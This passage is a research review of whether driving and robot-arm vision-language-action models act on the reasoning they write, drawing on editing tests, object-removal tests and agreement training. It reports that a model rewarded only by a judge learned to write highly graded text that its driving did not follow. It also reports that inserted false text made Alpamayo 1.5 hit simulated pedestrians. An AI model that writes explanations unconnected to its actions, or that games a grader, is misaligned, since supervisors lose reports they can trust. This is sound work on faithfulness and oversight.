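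An average can also hide how the effect is distributed. An effect of 0.60 meters could mean that every path moved by about that much, or that one path in ten moved by 6 meters and the others didn't move. An engineer would worry about those two models for different reasons. Subtracting the paraphrase's shift from the reversal's shift is also only approximate, because both are distances without a direction. If the paraphrase moved the path 0.10 meters to the left and the reversal moved it 0.70 meters to the right, the subtraction would give 0.60 meters, but the two paths would be 0.80 meters apart. If the paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, subtracting its shift makes the text look less important than it is.

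### Removing the object from the image

If a model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, researchers can remove the pedestrian from the image and let the model write new reasoning and plan a new path. This checks the text against the scene, which editing the text can't do. Manalu and colleagues ran this test on objects that each model had named in its reasoning as the cause of its action.

The object has to disappear from every frame and every camera, along with its shadow and reflections. Five people rated samples from three editing programs, and the researchers chose the program with the highest average score, 4.61 out of 5. They also discarded images that still revealed the object, such as one where the red glow of a car's taillights remained after the car was removed.

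One test removes a pedestrian mentioned in the explanation from the camera images and runs the model again. If the new explanation still mentions her, the model isn't basing it on what the cameras show. If the new explanation leaves her out but the car slows exactly as before, she may not have been the reason for slowing. The car may also have had a second reason to slow, such as a red light, so researchers have to read the new explanation and check the rest of the scene before they call the original unfaithful.

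When researchers remove a pedestrian from the image, the most reassuring result is that the text no longer mentions her and the car no longer slows. This shows that she affected both the text and the path, but not that the text affected the path, since the image could have changed each separately. To test whether the text affects the path, researchers have to put the pedestrian back and edit the text.

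## Do driving models act on the reasons they state?

Editing a driving model's reasoning can change the path it plans only if the text reaches the part of the network that does the planning. In the models researchers have tested most, the text does reach that part, but in different ways.

AutoVLA generates its reasoning and its path as one sequence. The reasoning comes first, followed by action tokens, which each stand for a short piece of movement. Every token can depend on all the tokens before it.

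ORION first answers three questions: what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what the car should do. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next. In a fourth round, the language model condenses the images and all three answers into a set of numbers. A separate generator draws the path from these numbers, without receiving the words of the answers.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 each write a single sentence that gives a decision and its cause. A separate network then turns random noise into a path in several steps. At each step, it can use the image features and the numbers the language model stored while writing the sentence. NVIDIA gave the newer model, Alpamayo 1.5, extra training that rewards agreement between its text and its path.

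In all these designs, camera data can also influence the path without passing through the words, so a model could learn to plan the path without using what it writes.

### Driving just as well without reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps a model drive. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 examples from recorded drives, and trained versions of the same model on different parts of it. The full examples contain camera images, text about the car's speed, recent movements and navigation command, and reasoning written by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had access to the path the human driver went on to take, so its reasoning justified an outcome it already had.

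The table gives scores out of 100 for paths three seconds long. One score compares the path with the human driver's, and the other comes from letting the model drive in a simulation.

| What the training examples contained | Match with human driver | Simulated driving | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.5% |
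| No record of recent movements | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.1% |
| No text about the car's state, movements or route | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.6% |

Removing the reasoning barely changed the model's performance, but performance severely worsened without the text about the car. Song and colleagues got similar results for the blind version when they used a second model. When they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model for planning good paths, its scores fell slightly. They propose that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and not a cause of the path.

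The blind car's score makes this conclusion less secure. A car without cameras can't detect a pedestrian, so a test on which it scores 92.9 must seldom depend on what is in the road. Over three seconds, most cars continue what they were doing. Song and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the benchmark. If cameras don't help on a test, we can't learn much from it about whether reasoning helps in scenes where both might matter.

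Another of their experiments is more revealing because it changes the input to an already trained model. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movements, so a car merging from the left appeared to have come from the right. The model's planned maneuver reversed too. In many cases the model still wrote reasons for turning left, which suited the scene, and then planned a right turn. They don't report the exact rate.

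Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, object that the comparison between separately trained models can't show whether any one model uses its reasoning. Testing that would require editing a model's reasoning while keeping the model and the scene the same. Two of Song and colleagues' experiments don't do this. One mirrored the recorded movements, which edited the text about the car but not the reasoning. The other paired the text about the car with images of a completely different scene, and models still scored well. Scores can also miss a change in the car's path, because two quite different paths can be equally good.

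### ORION and the scrambled words

In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues, who work on self-driving vehicles at Uber, published tests of ORION and both Alpamayo models in the CARLA driving simulator. They compared the speed changes each model stated with the ones it planned, then replaced the text.

ORION's words and actions agreed the most overall, matching on 74% to 100% of the road, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo 1.5, the figure dropped to 47% close to a crossing pedestrian, and to 13% at 10 to 20 meters from a stopped car in its lane. Early braking, which the comparison can count as a mismatch, accounts for some of this drop.

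However, ORION's text was often wrong. When it mentioned a nearby traffic light that was red, it got the color wrong almost half the time. In a hand-checked sample of 126 outputs, 14.3% contained answers that contradicted each other.

To test whether ORION's path depended on the text, Nguyen and colleagues took a passage the model had written as it braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty street. The passage described a clear road and recommended keeping the current speed, yet it shortened the distance the car planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.437 meters. When the researchers shuffled its words into nonsense, the planned distance still fell by 0.429 meters. Replacing the passage with the word "depicts," repeated, shortened the distance by 0.846 meters.

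They repeated the test with nine random starting points on two empty routes. The table shows the average change in planned distance, in meters.

| Inserted text | City street | Suburban street |
|---|---|---|
| The original passage | −0.43 | −0.31 |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.42 | −0.24 |
| "Depicts," repeated to the same length | −0.82 | −1.14 |
| "Depicts," three times per answer | +0.23 | +0.26 |
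| "Depicts," 150 times per answer | −3.72 | −5.32 |
| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| Stop for a red light | +0.22 | +0.13 |

Commands such as "stop for the red light" made ORION plan to go farther, the opposite of what a person reading them would expect. When it drove with these commands on the city street, its average speed rose from 6.45 meters per second to more than 8. The length of the command seems to be part of the reason, since repeating "depicts" a few times lengthened the planned path and repeating it many times shortened it. Word order may also matter, because shuffling the words weakened the effect by about a quarter on the suburban street.

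Changing ORION's text therefore changes its path, but not because of what the text means. The high agreement between its words and actions most likely comes from the images, which influence both. Someone who measured only agreement would have trusted the wrong model's explanations.

### Alpamayo 1.5 and the imaginary obstacle

Alpamayo 1.5's driving plans changed with the meaning of its text. On the empty city street, a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian shortened its planned distance over two seconds by 0.35 meters, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 meters. A sentence about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 meters. On the suburban street, the results for braking were similar, but the sentence about accelerating lengthened the distance by 0.23 meters.

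A few tenths of a meter can add up, because a car plans a new path many times while driving and each plan starts from the speed the previous one produced. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting the sentence about the stationary car, after 5.9 seconds the vehicle was 20.1 meters, or about a third of the route, behind where it would have been with its own text.

The model's own mistakes affected its driving just as strongly. On the suburban street, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, got stuck and failed to finish in all four attempts. When the sentence about accelerating replaced its own reasoning, it finished every time.

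Alpamayo R1 reacted in the same directions but much more weakly. Its planned distance fell by only 0.04 meters for the pedestrian and 0.07 meters for the car. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to Alpamayo 1.5's reinforcement learning. They may be right, but they note that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

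In the next test, the simulated road had obstacles on it, but the inserted text stated that the road was clear and that Alpamayo 1.5 should accelerate. The car had stopped every time when it used its own reasoning. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane.

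Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override camera input when an obstacle isn't visually prominent. Four runs per condition are too few to say that the pedestrian's position mattered, but the contrast with the stopped car is clear. Size may not be the only reason for this contrast, since the training data may also have included far more stopped cars than pedestrians standing in the road.

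The result shows a drawback of faithful reasoning. When a car acts on its text, the text gives a supervisor a useful account of what the car is doing, but a false sentence can also cause the car to run someone over. ORION is mostly protected from this danger because the meaning of its text has so little influence on its driving, but for the same reason the text is worthless as an explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes for Alpamayo as upper limits. NVIDIA trained the models on real driving, and CARLA's computer graphics look different, so the unfamiliar images probably weakened the cameras' influence and increased the text's. ORION had trained on images from CARLA, so its results don't have this problem.

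### Edits on recorded drives

Manalu and colleagues tested the two Alpamayo models on 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's own collection of recordings of real drives. They tested ORION on 799 scenes from the DriveLM collection, and AutoVLA on both collections.

The table shows how far each edit moved the path, as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The percentages are calculated from the average distances in the study, after subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase, as in the worked example in the previous section.

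| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Decision canceled | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

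For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text or replacing it with dots had more effect than changing its content. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did, which fits the simulator results. AutoVLA responded somewhat to a rewritten decision but hardly at all to a canceled one, so it's hard to argue that it was following the text's meaning.

Alpamayo R1 responded to rewriting but barely to the other two changes of meaning. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded substantially to all three. Its zero for deletion in the table means that removing the sentence moved its path no more than rewording it did, yet a wrong sentence moved the path noticeably. On ordinary recorded drives, the cameras and the car's recent motion seem enough to determine the path, and the text makes a difference mainly when it conflicts with them.

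This finding is a problem for anyone who wants to use the text as an explanation. A false sentence can push the car off course, but that doesn't show that the true sentence had much effect on the driving. If the car would have slowed for the pedestrian without writing anything, "slowing for the pedestrian" may describe what the car did without having helped cause it.

### Removing the object that the text names

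Manalu and colleagues' object-removal test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the objects in these models' explanations come from what the cameras show, because a model that produced typical driving explanations regardless of the scene would have failed the test.

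The paths were less consistent. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. After the researchers removed the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected every case by hand and found that the path didn't always match the new decision. They don't report how often the two differed.

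### Questions about causes

Asking a driving model direct questions might also show whether it understands the causes in a scene. For *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes, and people checked the scene descriptions behind them. The questions distinguish between things that affect the car now, such as a green light, things that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian waiting at the curb, and things that are merely visible, such as a car parked out of the way.

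Cosmos-Reason 2, a general model for reasoning about the physical world, did best of the 13 models, answering 70.6% of questions correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, although NVIDIA built it on a model from the same family. Chembu and colleagues suspect that its training caused the low score, because rewarding text that matches typical driving could discourage correct answers to unusual questions. They didn't retrain any model to check this. Some of the low scores may also reflect trouble with the answer format, since answers that the software couldn't read counted as wrong. ORION got every multiple-choice question wrong, probably for that reason.

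Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to how closely the models' paths matched the human driver's (correlation of −0.1). With so few models, a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. More importantly, answering questions is a different task from writing a reason before a maneuver, so a model's accuracy on the questions doesn't show whether it acts on the reasons it writes.

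Chembu and colleagues came closer to answering that question by asking models to plan a path for a changed scene, such as one in which the light had been red. They graded 1,000 such paths for most models. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5's stayed the same in 34.0% and changed meaningfully in the right direction in only 16.8%. A language model generated the correct paths, with checks for collisions and lane departures, because the changed scenes never happened and no driver's response could be recorded.

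They also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning in a single scene, where the car was accelerating through a green light. The replacement texts called for incompatible behavior, but the path didn't change, even when the researchers hid other inputs such as the camera images. This is the most negative result for Alpamayo 1.5 so far, and the hardest to reconcile with the others. One scene can't support a general conclusion, and the car had strong reason to keep going through a green light at an open intersection. But it is surprising that the text had no effect even without the images, because the same model braked for imaginary cars in the simulator. The path would also stay the same if the edited text never reached the path planner, so the test needs a scene where changing the text is known to change the path.

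### Why the verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5 differ

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning strong, while Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak, but their measurements are closer than these descriptions suggest. In Nguyen's simulator tests, reasoning text about braking shortened the planned distance by less than 0.4 meters. In Manalu's tests on recorded drives, rewriting the decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 meters more than paraphrasing it did, and moved the endpoint by 2.09 meters more. The effect described as weak has the larger figures, although the two sets aren't directly comparable because the studies looked at different lengths of path.

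The results differ largely because the two teams scaled the effects differently. Nguyen and colleagues divided the average effect by the spread of the measurements and got values of about 1 for braking text, which is large by the usual conventions. On this scale, a consistent effect can be large even if it is only a few tenths of a meter. Manalu and colleagues divided by the effect of blanking the cameras, which moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 meters on average.

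Even a perfectly faithful model would score below 100% on that second scale. Suppose a car writes "nudge left" and moves half a meter to the left. If someone changes the text to "nudge right" and the car fully obeys, it moves half a meter to the right instead. Its path has then shifted by at most 1 meter, about 30% of 3.28 meters. Alpamayo 1.5's 19% might therefore mean that it followed many of the edits, or that it followed large changes of speed only slightly. To tell which, researchers would need to work out how far each edit should have moved the path.

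The studies also used different scenes. Camera images of an empty road in an unfamiliar simulator contain little that could contradict the text, while images of a recorded street similar to the model's training data contain a lot. Both findings could be correct for the conditions tested. If so, the text would affect the driving most in unfamiliar or sparse surroundings, where the model is also most likely to write something false, as it did about the animals and speed bumps.

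The studies also tested different actions. Nguyen and colleagues measured only how far ahead the car planned to go, so their results concern speed. The strongest evidence against Alpamayo 1.5 concerns steering. In Manalu and colleagues' left-or-right comparison, Alpamayo 1.5's steering matched its own text in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. AutoVLA's steering matched in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV.

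Alpamayo 1.5's text may control its speed but not its steering. The editing results don't rule this out, because they combine forward and sideways movement into one distance. A rewritten decision that made the car brake would move its path a long way without changing the steering.

### Does the endpoint show which way the car moved?

The left-or-right test works well for a turn at an intersection, where the car ends up many meters to one side. AutoVLA's statements seem to be mostly about such turns, since on DriveLM the typical endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 meters apart. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the sentence and the turn. That would explain why its words and path agree so well even though changing the words has so little effect on the path.

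Alpamayo's examples are about nudging past a truck or a row of barricades, which may mean moving half a meter within the lane. A curve in the road can easily hide such a movement. The sideways distance that a bend adds is roughly the square of the distance traveled, divided by twice the bend's radius. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 300 meters, a car that drives 50 meters ends up about 50² ÷ (2 × 300) = 4.2 meters to the left of its original heading. If it nudges half a meter to the right on the way, it still ends up 3.7 meters to the left, so the test counts its text as wrong.

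Manalu and colleagues determine the side from the endpoint's sideways position and don't mention correcting for the road's shape. If left and right bends were equally common and unrelated to the nudges, a car that did exactly what it wrote could score close to 50%.

Curves can't explain everything, though. If Alpamayo 1.5 had nudged half a meter each way and stayed there, its "left" endpoints should on average be about a meter to the left of its "right" ones, because the bends would roughly cancel out. The typical endpoints were only 0.01 meters apart, and those of Alpamayo R1 were 0.27 meters apart. The endpoints alone don't show whether the cars failed to make the stated nudges or made them and returned to the middle of the lane by the end of the path, as a driver does after passing a parked truck.

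A fairer test would measure the car's distance from the center of its lane as it passes the object. Another would compare two paths planned from the same scene, one after "nudge left" and one after "nudge right." Both paths follow the same bend, so this comparison would remove the effect of the road. Manalu and colleagues' edited drives contain many such pairs, but the published results give only how far each path moved, not in which direction.

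## Do robot arms act on the reasons they state?

Robot arms are in some ways better than cars for testing whether stated reasoning affects behavior. A red light largely determines what a car should do, but an arm facing a table may have ten possible jobs, and the camera image alone doesn't show which one somebody wants done. Researchers can also count how often the arm finishes the job.

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the practice of having a robot arm write out its reasoning before it moves. The policy controlling the arm restates the task, writes a plan and picks the current subtask, such as moving to a carrot. It then writes a direction of movement and the positions of the gripper and objects in the image, and outputs an action.

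People can correct the arm's written reasoning. On the hardest tasks, the arm succeeded 32% of the time on its own and 80% of the time when the researchers used a person's feedback to rewrite the reasoning once per attempt. The text can therefore steer the arm. But the feedback gave the policy information it had lacked, so the experiment doesn't show how much the policy's own text guides it on tasks it can already do. Zawalski and colleagues warned that the policy could still depart from its stated plan.

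A team with several of the same members later investigated why the reasoning helps. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) left the reasoning out of some training examples so that the policy could work with or without it. On 90 simulated tasks, this policy succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing any reasoning, compared with 90.8% for one that always wrote its reasoning. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning to write the text, which trains the network to extract useful information such as where objects are.

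On a real arm with more varied tasks, however, writing the reasoning improved performance. Without it, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Foutter and colleagues treat usefulness and faithfulness as separate properties, and these experiments measured only usefulness.

### Making the arm act early

Writing before every movement is slow. The original method took about five seconds per step on a consumer graphics card. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, sped it up by reusing text from the previous step, since on average only 8.4% of the written plan changes from one step to the next. To check whether the actions still depended on the text, they introduced an action-faithfulness score:

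AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

Here A is the policy's action after it writes all its reasoning, and A_i is its action when the software makes it act after only the first i parts. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions. For example, if the full reasoning leads to a movement of 3 cm forward and 1 cm left, but stopping after the plan gives 1 cm forward and 1 cm right, the actions differ by 2 cm in each direction and the score is 2 + 2 = 4. A real action also includes rotation and a gripper command.

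Duan and colleagues interpret a higher score as greater faithfulness, because the action depended more on the missing text. But the score has the same limits as the tests that cut off or edit a driving model's text. A high score shows that the missing text affected the action, but not that the arm responded to the text's meaning or moved toward the object it had named.

The score was notably low when the policy had to act before writing anything, meaning that it acted much as it did with its full reasoning. Duan and colleagues think this is because they built the policy from an older one that never wrote reasoning. That would explain how the arm can manage without the text, but it makes the higher scores harder to interpret. If partial reasoning changes the action more than having none, the interruption itself may be responsible for the higher scores.

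The fastest version updates its reasoning in the background while the arm moves, so the arm often acts on slightly outdated text. It generally scored lower on faithfulness than the original method but had higher success rates, 77.5% versus 70.3% in simulation and 70% versus 64% on a real arm.

### The right reasoning for the wrong instruction

Two studies from 2026 reached apparently conflicting conclusions about the same model, which Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DeepThinkVLA*. The model writes a short passage about the objects in front of it and what to do next, then outputs ten small movements at once before writing again. It first learned from demonstrations with text written by other models. It then practiced tasks in simulation, earning a reward for finishing them and a small one for keeping to the format, but none for what the text meant.

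The passages contain less reasoning than their name suggests. They mostly describe the scene and state a subgoal. In a sample of 1,000 passages, only 38.2% had a phrase that explicitly linked the goal or the scene to the next step.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested whether correct text could make up for a wrong instruction. They took the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, part of a widely used simulated tabletop benchmark, and replaced the object names in each instruction, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box."

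In the repair test, the software ran the model twice at each step. The first run used the right instruction and the current image, and the software kept the model's text but discarded its movements. The second run used the wrong instruction and the saved text, and the arm carried out the resulting movements. The right instruction could therefore influence the arm only through the text.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
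|---|---|---|
| Right | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Wrong object | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Based on the right instruction | 59.3% |

Supplying the right reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points in success rate. All ten tasks improved (p = 0.001), but unevenly. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, while success at putting a wine bottle on a rack rose only from 0% to 10.0%. Because replacing the text changed the results, the text must have done more than repeat what the image already determined.

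Success was still 38.0 points below normal. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction may have continued to influence the arm directly, or the model may have had trouble with two contradictory texts. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from adding the right text and how much from removing the wrong text. That would require a test with the wrong instruction and no reasoning.

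The supplied text for the stove task ended with "Turn the knob on the stove," which is almost the original instruction. The arm may have followed that sentence as a second instruction and made little use of the description before it. If so, the text would still control the arm, even though the stated reasons might have little effect.

### Fingers that don't follow the text

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found much less connection between DeepThinkVLA's text and its movements. They had developed a way to correct the model's reasoning as it writes, but the more accurate text hadn't made the arm more successful, and they wanted to know why.

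The researchers examined 1,509 attempts at simulated tasks with changes in texture, lighting and surrounding objects. About 81% of the model's passages stated an intention to grasp or release something. For each of these, they compared the gap between the gripper's fingers before the passage with the gap during the next ten movements. They counted only changes of more than 2 mm.

The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, they moved 2 mm or less. When the stated intention was to release, the fingers closed 23.7% of the time and opened only 8.7%.

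Karnik and colleagues also replaced the text without changing the instruction, and ran each version on the same 100 attempts. The last column gives the share of edited passages after which the gripper command differed from the original run.

| Text supplied to the arm | Success | Gripper command changed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% | |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Reversed claims about holding an object | 87% | 26.7% |
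| Changed object names | 87% | 25.8% |
| Reversed positions | 88% | 24.2% |
| Reversed actions, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant, though with 100 attempts the test could have missed a real effect of up to about 10 points. Editing the text changed some of the gripper's commands, but not in a way that fits the text's meaning. Reversing the stated action should affect the gripper most, yet it changed fewer commands than gibberish did. Some of the changes may reflect only timing. If an edit makes the arm reach a bowl slightly sooner, the gripper will close at a different step than in the original run, even though the arm is doing the same job.

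### How long should an intention take?

Ten small movements are often too few to show whether an arm is acting on an intention, so the 9.0% figure may be less damning than it looks. A passage that ends with "pick up the bowl" may accurately describe an arm that is still crossing the table with its fingers open. If the fingers have already closed around the bowl, an intention to grasp it can't produce much more motion.

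Suppose moving a bowl to a plate takes 150 steps, or 15 rounds of writing and moving. If 81% of the written passages state an intention to grasp or release, that is about 12 passages. But the fingers only need to close once and open once, so even an arm that did exactly what it wrote would show matching finger motion after only about two of the 12 passages (17%), or perhaps a few more if the fingers took more than one round to move. By this rough calculation, the observed 9.0% is much closer to the best possible result than it seems.

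Slow execution doesn't explain why the fingers so often moved the opposite way. One likely reason is that the text sometimes describes a step the arm hasn't reached. In an example from Karnik and colleagues, the model wrote that it was holding a moka pot and would place it on the stove, but the gripper was empty. The arm would still have to close its fingers to pick up the pot. If it does so because of what the camera shows, it may complete the task while its operator reads a false account. A keyword search can also mistake "open the drawer" for a statement that the fingers will open, when the gripper usually has to close on the handle.

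A longer test would compare the stated subgoal with what the arm has achieved by the end of that part of the task. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) judge a different policy this way in *Do What You Say*. On familiar tasks, its written plans were always right, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. In one case, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the arm took the cream cheese. The finger test would count this as a match because the gripper closed as stated. Judging the whole subtask catches such mistakes, but it can't show whether an arm that picks up the soup was following its written plan or just the instruction.

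### When the text adds something

The two studies of DeepThinkVLA are easier to reconcile given the other information available to the arm. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place when they removed or changed the arm's reasoning, so the arm could still tell what to do. In Trinh and colleagues' repair test, the instruction was wrong and all ten tasks took place in the same scene with the same objects, so only the supplied text identified the right goal.

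Results from Yin and colleagues support this explanation. They replaced the model's reasoning with blank placeholders or random content and left the instruction unchanged. The table gives the success rates for the four groups of tasks, along with Trinh and colleagues' analysis of what the arm needs language for in each.

| Tasks | What language has to supply | Own text | Placeholders | Random text |
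|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The goal itself | 96.8% | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Long | Little, since the scene mostly determines the task | 94.2% | 93.6% | 87.8% |

Blank text made almost no difference, but random text cut success on the Goal tasks by more than a third. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model uses the text when it is there and otherwise relies on what it has learned to do from the image and instruction. Alpamayo 1.5 behaved similarly on recorded drives, where deleting its text had little effect but a wrong sentence changed its path.

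The text also mattered somewhat more when familiar movements no longer worked. When the arm's joints were limited in unfamiliar ways, the final model succeeded 72.6% of the time with its own text and 68.8% with placeholders. Without the limits, the figures were 97.0% and 96.5%.

As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on reasoning text seems to help more than writing it during a task. A version of DeepThinkVLA that never learned to write reasoning succeeded 93.8% of the time under normal conditions, 3.2 points below the full model. Blanking out the full model's reasoning text lowered its success rate by only 0.5 points.

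In Yin and colleagues' test, random text lowered success by an average of 11.7 points, but gibberish had no such effect in Karnik and colleagues' test. The instruction was correct in both. Gibberish may disrupt a model less than text about the wrong things, but Karnik and colleagues' changes to object names had no clear effect either. Their success rates combine different tasks, so they could have missed a large effect on Goal tasks if few of the 100 attempts were Goal tasks. Testing both teams' edits on the Goal tasks with the same copy of the model would help explain why the results differ.

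If the arm has misheard "stove" as "cream cheese," correcting its written reasoning will help, but the operator should also correct the instruction, because leaving it wrong could still cause many failures. If the instruction was right, correcting the reasoning may change very little.

### What the simulator leaves out

All the evidence about whether DeepThinkVLA uses its text comes from simulation. Yin and colleagues also tried the model on a real two-armed robot, but they didn't test what happened when they changed the model's text. In 20 attempts at each of three tasks, the robot succeeded 55% of the time at stacking bowls, 45% at passing a block from one gripper to the other and 35% at arranging colored blocks. They used a version of the model that hadn't practiced by trial and error, because practicing on a real robot would have been unsafe.

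When Trinh and colleagues ran the same 200 attempts four times in simulation, each attempt ended the same way every time. If a result changed when they changed the text, they could therefore rule out chance variation between runs as the cause. On a real arm, a bowl might slip in one attempt and not in the next, so researchers would need many more attempts to detect the same effect.

However, the simulator checks only whether the arm achieves the goal. An arm that knocks over a bottle on its way to the stove can still succeed, and one that fails may have gone after the wrong object or dropped the right one. Trinh and colleagues didn't score whether the arm pursued the goal in the wrong instruction, so the 38-point shortfall doesn't show how often it followed that instruction.

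Written reasoning may matter more on a real arm than in simulation. Kitchens are less predictable than a familiar simulated table, and written reasoning helped on real hardware in both the experiments with human corrections and Chen and colleagues' varied tasks. But those experiments used other policies, and a real arm may also produce more false statements when its camera faces glare, clutter or unfamiliar objects. To find out whether DeepThinkVLA's text would help or mislead a real arm, researchers would have to repeat the repair test on a physical robot, using instructions that people actually misspoke or the robot misheard.

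## Can training or checks during operation make stated reasons more faithful?

Suppose a driving model writes "slow down for the cyclist" but plans a path at full speed. Engineers can train the model so that its text and path agree more often, reject paths that don't fit the text, or correct the text while the model is still writing it. Training for agreement has a built-in weakness, because the model can earn the reward either by slowing down or by keeping its speed and writing "the cyclist is out of the way." If it learns to change the text instead of the path, its explanations will look better but still have no influence on its driving.

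### Rewarding agreement in Alpamayo

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training a driving model for agreement between its stated reasons and its actions. The model first learns to imitate recorded drives that come with written reasons. It then generates several answers for each scene, software scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Part of the score comes from a second AI model, which compares the reasoning with a reference text and grades it from 0 to 5. Another part rewards smooth paths that avoid collisions and stay close to the human driver's.

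To compute the agreement reward, software breaks the planned path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left." A set of rules extracts the intended behavior from the text and compares it with those movements. The model gets 1 point if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the rules can't extract an intended behavior.

NVIDIA tried different rewards on a small version of the model:

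| Training | Judge's grade | Agreement | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the judge's grade, the text improved but agreed less with the driving. The model had learned to write text the judge graded highly without driving accordingly. Rewarding agreement reversed this and also improved the paths. In one scene, the text called for stopping at a stop sign and then moving off. The model trained only by imitation stopped halfway and stayed there, while the one trained for agreement did what the text described.

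A high agreement score still doesn't show that the text controls the path. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, replacing the text changed the path more in Alpamayo 1.5, which had this extra training, than in the released Alpamayo R1, which hadn't. But the two models also differ in other ways, so the training may explain only part of the difference.

The agreement also doesn't hold in every test. The reward covers steering, but Alpamayo 1.5 did no better than chance on Manalu and colleagues' left-or-right test. Bends in the road may explain some of that. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulator, when the car was moving at 2 to 4 meters per second, the model planned to hold its speed on 2,124 of 2,125 one-meter stretches of road, whether its text called for speeding up or slowing down.

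The simulator's unfamiliar images and the model's design may both be part of the cause. NVIDIA applies reinforcement learning to a path that the language model writes as tokens, but the car follows a path that a separate network generates. Even if training makes the first path agree with the model's stated reasons, the second path may not agree with them.

### Better paths without better reasons

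Foutter and colleagues checked whether reinforcement learning had improved Alpamayo's reasoning along with its driving. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the reasoning the model wrote before and after this training, both times without a navigation instruction. The annotator judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version of the model had planned a path closer to the human driver's.

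The trained version's sideways position improved most reliably where its text had also improved. But it often improved where both texts misdescribed the scene, and even where the earlier version's text was better. When the two texts were of similar quality, position along the road improved by similar amounts whether or not they fitted the scene. Dividing 200 scenes into six groups leaves few in each, so the exact pattern is uncertain. Still, a shorter distance to the human driver's path is poor evidence that a model's reasons have improved.

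### Pinocchio's five checks

Foutter and colleagues turned their five consistency checks into a training reward. For each check, a fairly small vision-language model called Pinocchio estimates the probability that the two parts being compared are consistent. For example, it judges whether the path for the next six seconds matches the driving model's decision to change lanes.

To train the critic, the researchers collected 40,000 examples in four equal groups:

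- annotated human drives
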